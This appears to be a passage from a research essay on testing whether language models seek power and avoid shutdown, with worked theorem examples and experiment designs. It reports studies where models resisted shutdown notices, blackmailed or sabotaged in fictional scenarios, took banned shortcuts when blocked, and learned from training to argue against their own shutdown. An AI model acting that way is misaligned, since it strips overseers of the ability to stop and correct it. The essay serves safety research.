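A model's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, even the largest models chose their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Among other findings, the models avoided tedium. They chose shorter tasks when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative.

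The 24-prompt test could give distorted results because choosing the larger set requires a second decision and choosing D does not. A model that tends to take the shorter route would choose D too often and appear to avoid options. The researcher can prevent this by adding a step after D in which the agent has to confirm the outcome, so that both choices take the same amount of work.

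## The second prediction: more power-seeking with longer horizons

The 24-prompt test awards its points once, at the end, so how far ahead the agent looks makes no difference. The test therefore can't check the second prediction, that agents seek more power as their horizon gets longer. None of the theorems shows that power-seeking rises steadily with the discount factor, although people often present this prediction as something the theorems prove.

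### What the theorems say about the discount factor

Proposition 6.9, which covers the choice between the left and right doors, holds at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, but it doesn't establish that the majority in favour of the right door grows as γ rises. The shutdown results, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, apply only at γ = 1, so they can't establish a trend either.

Turner and colleagues do prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. But this result doesn't establish which action is optimal.

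POWER itself needn't rise with the horizon. In the hallway world with random rewards, it stays at 2/3 in the right-hand corners but falls from 2/3 to 7/12 in the lower left corner as γ goes from 0 to 1. The gap between the two rooms' lower corners grows from 0 to 1/12, which is consistent with more power-seeking at longer horizons. But when the agent can immediately undo a move, the gap in POWER between the states before and after the move shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

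### A corridor to three lasting options

A small example shows when the horizon does matter. An agent can shut down or enter a corridor, from which it moves to one of three states where it can stay forever. Every state has its own random reward between 0 and 1, and "off" gives its reward at every step, as in the hallway world.

Call the reward for being off d, the corridor's reward c and the best of the three lasting rewards M. Shutting down earns γd/(1−γ), and staying on earns γc + γ²M/(1−γ). Multiplying both by (1−γ)/γ shows that staying on is better when

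(1 − γ)c + γM > d

When γ is near 0, the agent compares c with d. Each is larger for half of all goals, so staying on is optimal for half of them. When γ = 1, the agent compares M with d. The four lasting rewards, including the one for "off", are equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of goals.

For values of γ in between, the left-hand side is a weighted average of c and M, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that a random d falls below it equals its value. Since c averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, the left-hand side averages 1/2 + γ/4, which is the share of goals for which staying on is optimal.

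That comes to 52.5% at γ = 0.1, 72.5% at 0.9 and 74.75% at 0.99. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the horizon from about 10 steps to 100 but adds only 2.25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 6,000 randomly drawn goals for each horizon. Detecting the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 would take about 90 for each.

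The whole effect comes from the delay. If the agent could reach any of the three lasting states in one step, staying on would be optimal for three quarters of goals at every γ. With a corridor ten steps long, the share is 1/2 + γ¹⁰/4, which is 59% at γ = 0.9 and 73% at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon makes a big difference only if the extra options are about as many steps away as the agent's horizon is long.

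A longer horizon can also make immediate shutdown more attractive. Suppose an agent can either shut down at once or run one of three one-step errands, each of which ends in the same permanent standby state. Running an errand is optimal for a fraction 3/4 − γ/4 of goals, because a short-sighted agent cares about having three errands to choose from, while a patient one mostly compares standby with "off".

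### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* does tie shutdown avoidance to the discount factor. Its result concerns the goal an agent learns in training, which may differ from the reward its developers used.

They call a goal *training-compatible* if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, for instance, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

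Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot get from there to any state it visited in training. Rewards for unvisited states don't affect the agent's behavior in training, so permuting them turns one training-compatible goal into another. This meets the requirement in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem that every permuted goal stay within the set of goals being considered.

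The rearrangement takes a goal that makes shutdown optimal and swaps just two of its rewards, the one for being shut down and the one for a *recurrent* state, which the agent can keep returning to with certainty. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward once but the recurrent state's reward at every visit. The relevant quantity is V, the expected discounted number of visits, in which a visit at step t counts as γ to the power t−1.

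Suppose V is greater than 1. If the agent preferred shutdown before the swap, the shutdown reward must have been at least V times the recurrent state's reward. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward, and the agent collects it V times. Shutdown gives the smaller reward only once, so it is no longer optimal.

Each recurrent state with V above 1 gives a different swap. If there are n such states, the swaps turn every goal that favours shutdown into n goals that favour avoiding it, and no two swaps produce the same goal. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

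The horizon affects the calculation through V. If the agent first reaches a state at step k and then stays there, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ). The table gives V for three lasting states that the agent can reach at steps 2, 3 and 5.

| γ | V, step 2 | V, step 3 | V, step 5 | n | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 1.63 | 0.80 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.05 | 3 | 3/4 |

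A longer horizon lets more distant states qualify, so the guaranteed minimum share rises in steps, though the true share can be far higher. This theorem also allows more randomness than the ones that require an exact copy of a set of outcomes. It still holds if chance events delay the agent, provided that the agent is certain to reach the state eventually and V stays above 1.

### One payment or many

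The prediction depends on whether the agent receives the reward for shutdown once or forever. In the one-step corridor with γ = 0.9, if the agent receives the reward for "off" only once, even a small reward that it can collect repeatedly can be worth more than that single large one.

The zero point of the rewards also starts to matter. If "off" gives a reward at every step forever, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every path's total by the same amount and changes no choice. If "off" gives a reward only once, the same subtraction turns staying on into a long series of losses that shutdown would end. The table shows the share of goals for which staying on is optimal.

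| Payment for "off" | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Once | over 99.9% | about 5% |

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that rewards are nonnegative, which rules out the right-hand column. But someone writing a prompt may choose between the columns without noticing. "You earn points for every turn you are running" and "every turn you are running costs points" belong in different columns, and a patient agent that follows its instructions should stay on under the first and shut down under the second. An experiment that found more shutdown avoidance with longer horizons might only be measuring the effect of which sentence the researcher wrote.

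### Whether training draws goals at random

To predict a trained agent's behavior from a count of goals, we need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set, which is one of the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges this assumption with an example. You come across someone's pet albino snake, unattended, for the first time. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If every goal that fits your past behaviour were equally likely, the chance that you walk away would be at most one half, and it would shrink with each misdeed added to the list. But you have learned what theft is, and a person who wouldn't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. Thorstad argues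 that language models also learn general features of situations, and so could work out from other cases that they should honour a shutdown request.

The assumption looks even worse if states are transcripts. Almost every long conversation is new, word for word, so training would leave a model's goals unconstrained in nearly all of them. Yet models give sensible answers to prompts nobody has written before. The CoinRun agent's behavior also fits Thorstad's objection better than it fits a random draw. The agent went to the end of the level, a simple target it could have learned from training, whereas arbitrary rewards for unseen states could have sent it anywhere.

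A weaker assumption would still give a bound. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each goal that favours avoiding it, the guaranteed chance of avoidance is n/(n+w). With w = 12, that is 20% for three recurrent states and almost 99% for a thousand, so enough recurrent states would outweigh any fixed bias towards accepting shutdown. Thorstad's example suggests that the bias isn't fixed, because thinking of a new way to mistreat the snake doesn't make mistreatment more likely. If w grows in proportion to n, the guarantee doesn't improve.

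How far training carries over to new situations is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. This result counts against the snake argument, because the training cases were about as similar to the test scenarios as garden snakes are to albino ones.

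Those transcripts showed the right actions but often left out the reasons for them. When Kutasov and colleagues used responses that reasoned openly about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind took it to about 1%. They got a similar improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth that size, in which the model only advised users who had dilemmas and never faced temptation itself. The model trained on this smaller dataset also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test.

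In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories were about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report further successes. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these tests covered new forms of the same failures, and generalizing to those is easier than generalizing from giving advice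 to refusing to commit blackmail.

However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, didn't carry over well to tasks where the model used tools.

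However, poor carry-over doesn't justify assuming a random draw. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, which includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one of their tests, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that falls back on these stories may well resist shutdown more often than its developers want, but not because of the number of recurrent states.

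The source of a model's training data can matter as well. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had learned from example answers written by another model, its "teacher". One was a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carry the trait. So two datasets that look equally harmless can lead to different behaviour. This makes the learned goal hard to predict, but it doesn't make every compatible goal equally likely.

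Apollo Research's framework for measuring why traits spread in reinforcement learning might eventually provide estimates to replace the uniform draw. Until then, n/(n+1) is best read as a count of goals. Rearranging the numbers in a prompt can't test it as a prediction about trained agents, because that prediction concerns the goals that training produces. Testing it would require putting many separately trained models in the same unfamiliar situation.

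### What a horizon is for a prompted model

Researchers don't set a discount factor when they prompt a language model. To vary the horizon, they can state how many turns remain, give the agent a longer task or tell it to be patient. These changes are easy to confuse, but they test different things.

Stating the number of turns comes closest to the mathematics. The theorems use discounted rewards over an infinite future, but in the corridor world a fixed number of turns works just as well. With T turns and no discounting, staying on is better when c + (T−1)M > Td. Dividing by T gives the earlier condition with γ = 1 − 1/T, so ten turns correspond exactly to γ = 0.9. This correspondence requires points to accumulate every turn.

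A longer task extends the horizon, but it also lengthens the transcript, which brings in goal drift, and gives the agent more chances to do something unusual. An agent that never looked ahead but had a constant 1% chance of grabbing some extra permission at each turn would do so at least once in about 10% of ten-turn runs and 63% of hundred-turn runs. Arike and colleagues varied how long their trading agents pursued profit, but each extra quarter also added to the transcript, so their results don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

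An instruction to be patient can be precise or vague. "A point next turn is worth 90% of a point now" states a discount factor in words, though the model has to do the arithmetic. "Think about the long term" may remind the model to plan, or it may sound like advice to preserve its ability to act, advice that Hoscilowicz's pro-instrumental suffix gave explicitly.

A model may also have its own time preference from training. One way to measure it is to offer the agent 10 points now or some larger number two turns later, and raise the second offer until the agent switches. An agent that switches at 12 points has an implied discount factor of about 0.91 per turn. If the factor is constant, delaying both offers by ten turns shouldn't change the point at which it switches. The agent should also have to play out the turns instead of just stating a choice, and waiting shouldn't involve extra work,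 because the avoidance of tedium that Wang and colleagues found would look like impatience.

### Changing one number in the prompt

The corridor can be adapted to test the effect of the horizon. At the start, the agent chooses once between "off" and a corridor that takes ten turns to cross. If it chooses the corridor, it also names the lasting state it will go to, and the software calculates the total points. The prompt gives the number of turns and each state's points per turn, using the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. There are 120 ways to assign these values to the five states. Only the number of turns changes between conditions, so the transcript stays the same length.

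With ten turns in total, the agent never gets past the corridor, and staying on is best in 60 of the 120 prompts. That number increases to 84 with 20 turns and 90 with 30, then stops rising. An agent that always maximizes its points would choose "off" as often with 3,000 turns as with 30, so a researcher who compared only those two horizons could wrongly conclude that it ignores the future.

Going from 10 turns to 30 should switch the agent from "off" to staying on in 36 prompts and from staying on to "off" in 6, but the totals show only the net change. In one of those six, "off" gives 6 points per turn, the corridor gives 10 and the best lasting state gives 3. Over ten turns, staying on earns 100 points and shutting down earns 60, but over thirty turns staying on earns 160 and shutting down earns 180. A model that treats a long horizon as a cue to keep running will get these six prompts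 wrong, even if its total is about right.

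## The third prediction: avoiding shutdown

An agent that fits the power-seeking theorems should avoid shutdown when shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and accept shutdown when that serves the goal. Corollary 6.14 and Krakovna and Kramar's n/(n+1) bound are counts of how many goals favour each choice, and both allow for goals that favour shutdown. In most experiments on language models, though, shutdown interrupts a task that the researchers have told the model to finish, so these experiments test only the first half of the prediction.

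### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a result about shutdown that doesn't require counting goals. The result concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, not what it expects to happen after a press or without one.

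Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and it expects to discover 8 if it keeps running and 3 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent then discovers 5.5 facts on average if it leaves the button alone, 7.5 if it tries to prevent a press and 3.5 if it tries to cause one. If we swap the 8 and the 3, trying to prevent a press gives 3.5 and trying to cause one gives 7.5.

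Thornley's First Theorem generalises this. An agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what it expects from shutdown will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
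- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about everything else that happens.
- Shifting probability between two prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X at the expense of Y.

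The theorem describes an agent after training and relies on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, so Turner's objection to the word "reward" doesn't apply. But the theorem doesn't predict which outcome an agent will prefer. Thornley's Second Theorem partly fills this gap by adding *completeness*, the condition that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or finds them equally good. Suppose the fact-finder prefers more facts to fewer, and can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. An agent that cares enough about its work to be useful will therefore usually care whether someone presses the button.

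In the Third Theorem, Thornley shows that agents with even a little patience will sometimes make sacrifices to influence the shutdown button, and that more patient agents will make larger ones. For example, suppose an agent would give up one fact today to discover two more tomorrow, and would rather keep working tomorrow than be shut down. By transitivity, it prefers losing a fact today and continuing tomorrow to keeping the fact and being shut down.

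### What a request changes

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request can change an agent's choice by changing its beliefs or preferences. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

The effect on beliefs is compatible with the theorem. If people ask the fact-finder to shut down, it may conclude that continuing is dangerous. Suppose it now estimates a 20% chance of a disaster as bad as losing 50 facts. Staying on is then worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 50 = −3.6, which is less than the 3 it expects from shutdown, so it should try to get someone to press the button.

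The effect on preferences breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because an agent that respects human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the button. If the agent counts tampering as a loss of 3 facts, preventing shutdown is worth only 4.5 facts, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley doubts that developers could train an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

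Their disagreement is mostly about future agents with far more power than current models. But for experiments, Thorstad's reply implies that a shutdown notice without reasons and a shutdown request with reasons are different tests. A notice that interrupts maths homework gives a model little reason to think that finishing the homework would do harm.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Early experiments relied on written scenarios. *Exploring language model behaviours for shutdown avoidance* describes prompts that cast the model as a capable, goal-directed agent, made it aware of possible shutdowns and then offered it a loophole. Van der Weij and colleagues also used written scenarios in 2023. Such prompts can show whether a model can work out that shutdown would interfere with its goal, but they make the expected behaviour almost obvious.

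In a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). The 2026 paper's own experiment makes a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", and the paper cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

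Thorstad reports that Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish instead gave thirteen models a task, solving a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

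When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt clarified that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a peak of 97% for models explicitly told not to interfere, presumably from another version of the prompt.

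If the model's goal is to finish the problems, the theory predicts the high rates seen without an instruction. The low rates with an instruction don't refute it, because the instruction changes the goal, as Hoscilowicz's anti-instrumental suffix does.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated whether unclear instructions could explain the resistance. Thorstad reports that they strengthened the instruction to allow shutdown and told three models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. Resistance fell to zero, even when the prompt said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. In another version, the request to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

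The two groups disagree less than these results might suggest. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. But they dispute that clear instructions remove it in every model, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under the strongest wording. Both sets of results come from one kind of task, in which continuing did no real harm.

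### Requests an agent can check

Newer models mostly stop when told to, at least if they can verify who is telling them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents' work. They took 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations with real developers. They cut each recording at ten points, added each of six requests in turn and asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator.

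The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5's rate was at most 0.1% in all three settings.

In separate runs without the signature check, the Terminal-Bench rate was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. Part of this may be ordinary caution, because an outsider can plant text in a file telling an agent to stop. When Biyani and colleagues planted such requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. A model that ignores every request to stop will do well on planted requests and badly on real ones, so a shutdown test should include both.

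Mistrust doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the software had confirmed the signature. A second model classified the reasons the models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22.0%. On SWE-bench, they mentioned that the work was nearly finished in 14.4% and gave no reason in about half. When ordered to stop because of a budget limit, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

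The request with the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections, out of six, was one in which the agent was told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. On SWE-chat its rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. That fits the theory, because shutdown can't get in the way of a goal that no longer exists. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the SWE-chat rate was almost as low, at 0.4%, for an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, which didn't cancel the task.

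### Four explanations for resistance

A model might resist shutdown during a task for several reasons. It may have worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its stated goal, it may habitually finish whatever it starts, it may be unsure which instruction takes priority, or it may be imitating stories in which AIs fight to survive. For each explanation, the table shows what a model would do in three situations if that explanation alone applied.

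| Explanation | Task unfinished | Task already finished | Shutdown serves the goal better than finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Resists | Accepts | Accepts, or brings it about |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resists | Accepts | Resists |
| Ambiguous instructions | Depends on wording | Accepts | Accepts |
| Imitation of survival stories | Resists | Resists | Resists |

In the maths test, models always complied after they had submitted their answers, which counts against imitation as the main cause. This result doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations.

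If a model resists shutdown so that it can finish some maths problems, it is reasoning instrumentally about that goal. The theorems don't require a lasting desire to survive. An agent given a new goal in every conversation could conclude each time that staying on would help, and would then show the predicted tendency across goals. So evidence against a general survival drive isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. Whether a model has such a drive still matters for safety, because developers can more easily override a goal that came from the prompt than one that the model brings to every conversation.

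A habit of finishing tasks differs from instrumental reasoning because it doesn't respond to consequences. Arike and colleagues found something similar in trading agents that seemed to continue their earlier pattern of actions.

The best evidence on whether usefulness matters comes from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. The rules allowed the shortcut in two versions of their tasks, but it helped in only one. The models used the helpful shortcut in about 8% of runs and the useless one in about 0.5%. When the rules banned the shortcut but left no honest way to finish, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Vague rules raised it by 4.8 percentage points, so ambiguity seems to contribute too. The existential wording lowered it by only 0.5 points, and we would expect a larger change if models were mainly reacting to the theme of survival. Most of the seven tasks involved resources, accounts or other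 controls rather than the agent's own shutdown, so these rates can't settle the question for shutdown alone.

The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the model took a shortcut to complete the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they could officially report that they were stuck. A shutdown experiment that gives a model no way to report being stuck may therefore overstate its tendency to avoid shutdown.

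Lynch and colleagues varied goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately in simulated companies. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that they tested 16 models with harmless business goals. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's direction or a threat of replacement could trigger harmful behaviour, and that the models behaved ethically when neither was present. The harmful behaviour therefore didn't always depend on a conflict with the assigned goal. Replacement may still interfere with that goal, but not if the successor would pursue it equally well. Resistance in that case would be hard to explain by the assigned goal alone.

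Training on text can teach a model to defend its own existence. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that argued against shutdown because accumulated context and unfinished work would be lost. The behaviour carried over to 36 new scenarios and was strongest after training on answers with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing. This makes the imitation explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training data have the same effect.

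Two other designs could help isolate imitation. *Existential Indifference* describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues that asks a model to judge a software upgrade, once as the program in use and once as its possible replacement. A model that judges only on the merits should weigh the switching costs the same way in both roles. Potter and colleagues studied models that act to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) reported the researchers' suggestion that such behaviour might reflect human patterns of protecting others. An agent has no instrumental reason to protect another model that does nothing for the agent's goal.

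### A goal that shutdown serves

The most informative control is a goal that the agent can best achieve by shutting down. In the maths test, for example, a model might have seven problems left when the shutdown notice arrives. The prompt could offer 10 points for each correct answer and a bonus of more than 70 points for shutting down immediately, and say that either choice is allowed.

If the model can solve all seven problems, finishing is worth 70 points. An agent that only maximizes points will turn down a bonus of 60 for shutting down but accept one of 80. An agent that values staying on at an extra 15 points will shut down only if the bonus exceeds 85, and an agent with a rigid habit of finishing will never shut down. Raising the bonus until the model chooses to shut down therefore measures how many points it will give up to keep running. Telling the model that both choices are allowed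 also removes the worry that accepting the points means disobeying someone.

Because a model that does nothing will appear to accept an automatic shutdown, half the runs should require the model to act to shut down, and the other half should require it to act to stay on. When shutdown serves its goal, an agent that reasons instrumentally should act in the first half and do nothing in the second, whereas a passive model would do nothing in either.

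Researchers could also use goals without points. An agent that has to minimise a computer's electricity use, with no other work to do, may do best by switching itself off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some dangerous forms of instrumental convergence, and respond to the worry that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down. Thornley's theorem explains the worry, because an agent that prefers shutdown has a reason to cause it.

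The closest evidence on such goals comes from written choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training agents to be neutral about when they shut down, but it also reports tests of models before this training. Its October 2026 update gives results for four open-weight models. Each prompt described a task with a score from 0 to 10, two possible shutdown times and an action that would change the probability of each.

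In one example, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a later one with a score of 9. It can spend time on an action that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The action raises its average score from 5.1 to 5.5. On 500 prompts like this, the models took the action in 80.5% to 98.7% of answers before any extra training.

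In a control, the action made early shutdown more likely but improved the scores available at the given shutdown times. The same models took it in 97.6% to 99.6% of answers. When influencing shutdown lowered both the average score and the score at each shutdown time, they influenced it in only 1.0% to 5.5% of answers. These models seem to treat the time of shutdown mostly as a means to a better score, and they will make it earlier or later to get one. A fixed attachment to running or imitation of survival stories would have difficulty explaining this behavior.

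Scores listed in a prompt may be easy for a model to follow, even if the prompt also asks it to consider what it wants. The test doesn't show what the model would do midway through a long job with real tools. It also doesn't make shutdown itself the goal, as the bonus in the maths test would. But it shows that researchers can separate a preference for running longer from a preference for the results of running longer.

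### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen and colleagues try to remove the incentive to influence shutdown by giving agents preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when comparing two short runs or two long ones, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

Cullen and colleagues want the agent to have a *preferential gap* between a short run and a long one, where it ranks neither above the other and a small improvement to one needn't change that. This differs from valuing the two equally. If the agent valued 3 facts in a short run exactly as much as 3 in a long one, it would have to prefer 4 facts in the long run to 3 in the short one.

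Such gaps violate completeness, the key assumption of Thornley's Second Theorem. They also mean that the framework of Turner and colleagues doesn't cover the agent, because a reward function assigns every path a total, and any two totals can be compared.

In training, the agent faces the same situation 32 times. The reward for each run is its score divided by the best score possible at the chosen length. This reward is discounted more heavily the more often the agent has already chosen that length. The best strategy is to vary the length at random and do the work as well as possible at each length.

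The method only partly worked. The update of *Towards shutdownable agents* compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on task scores, using the same 500 prompts. Models trained with the method were less likely to give something up to delay shutdown. The share of answers in which they did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 percentage points lower when delaying shutdown would raise the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. But on the main test, they still gave something up to delay shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers. The researchers had rerun the experiments after finding that the order of the options partly drove their earlier results.

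Thorstad objects that neutral agents can give up a lot of value. In one of the training prompts, the best analysis scores 5 if the model shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down later. A perfectly neutral agent picks each shutdown time with equal probability and averages 7, while an ordinary agent runs longer and gets 9. If the longer run scored 900, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary sense of the word, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this.

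## What a positive or negative result would show

Suppose a model faces the repaired office scenario under all 24 prompts, and it keeps its account open in 12 and closes it in the other 12. From Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, we expected it to keep the account open at least three times as often as it closed it. The prediction has failed, and we can work out what else failed by writing down the steps that led to the prediction.

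### From theorem to prediction

1. The theorem: if an agent's choices depend only on the expected values of its options, and one action offers three copies of what another offers, then every orbit has at least three times as many goals favouring the larger set as the smaller one.
2. The applicability claim: this model chooses by the values in its prompt, and this text world really offers those options.
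3. The sampling premise: the prompts are a whole orbit, or a random sample from one.
4. The prediction: prompts under which the model keeps the account open outnumber the others by at least three to one, give or take chance.

If the prediction is false, the applicability claim or the sampling premise must be false, because the theorem itself is proven. In this example the researcher used all 24 prompts, so the sampling premise is true by construction and the applicability claim must be false. Perhaps the points didn't affect the model's choices, or perhaps they did but its earlier choice didn't take the later one into account. If the researcher had instead used a list of ordinary user requests, or had discarded refusals, the sampling premise would be the first one to doubt.

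A correct prediction is harder to interpret than a failed one, because false premises can lead to a true conclusion. A model that keeps its account open under all 24 prompts satisfies the prediction even though the points don't influence its choices. A correct prediction therefore supports the applicability claim only to the extent that rival explanations predicted a different result.

### An example with made-up numbers

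Three rough hypotheses about a model are that it follows the values in its prompt, that it avoids shutdown whatever those values are, and that it accepts shutdown by default. We assign them starting probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The researcher first interrupts a single task with a shutdown notice, and the model carries on in most runs. Suppose the chance of this result was 90% if the model follows its prompt, 90% if it always avoids shutdown and 10% if it accepts shutdown by default. To apply Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.04, and then rescales these products to add up to 1.

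The researcher then runs the 24 prompts and checks whether the model closes the account when closing has the highest payoff and keeps it open otherwise. Suppose the chance of that pattern is 80% for a model that follows its prompt, 2% for one that always avoids shutdown, and 1% for one that accepts shutdown by default.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After a high avoidance rate | Then the choices follow the values | Or they don't |
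|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 30% | 47% | 97% | 15% |
| Always avoids shutdown | 30% | 47% | 2% | 74% |
| Accepts shutdown by default | 40% | 7% | under 1% | 11% |

The high avoidance rate counts heavily against default acceptance, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two hypotheses because both predicted it. Repeating the same task a thousand times wouldn't separate them. The high resistance rates in the maths test have the same limitation. The published evidence that comes closest to separating them is from Cullen and colleagues, whose untrained models made shutdown earlier or later depending on which improved their scores.

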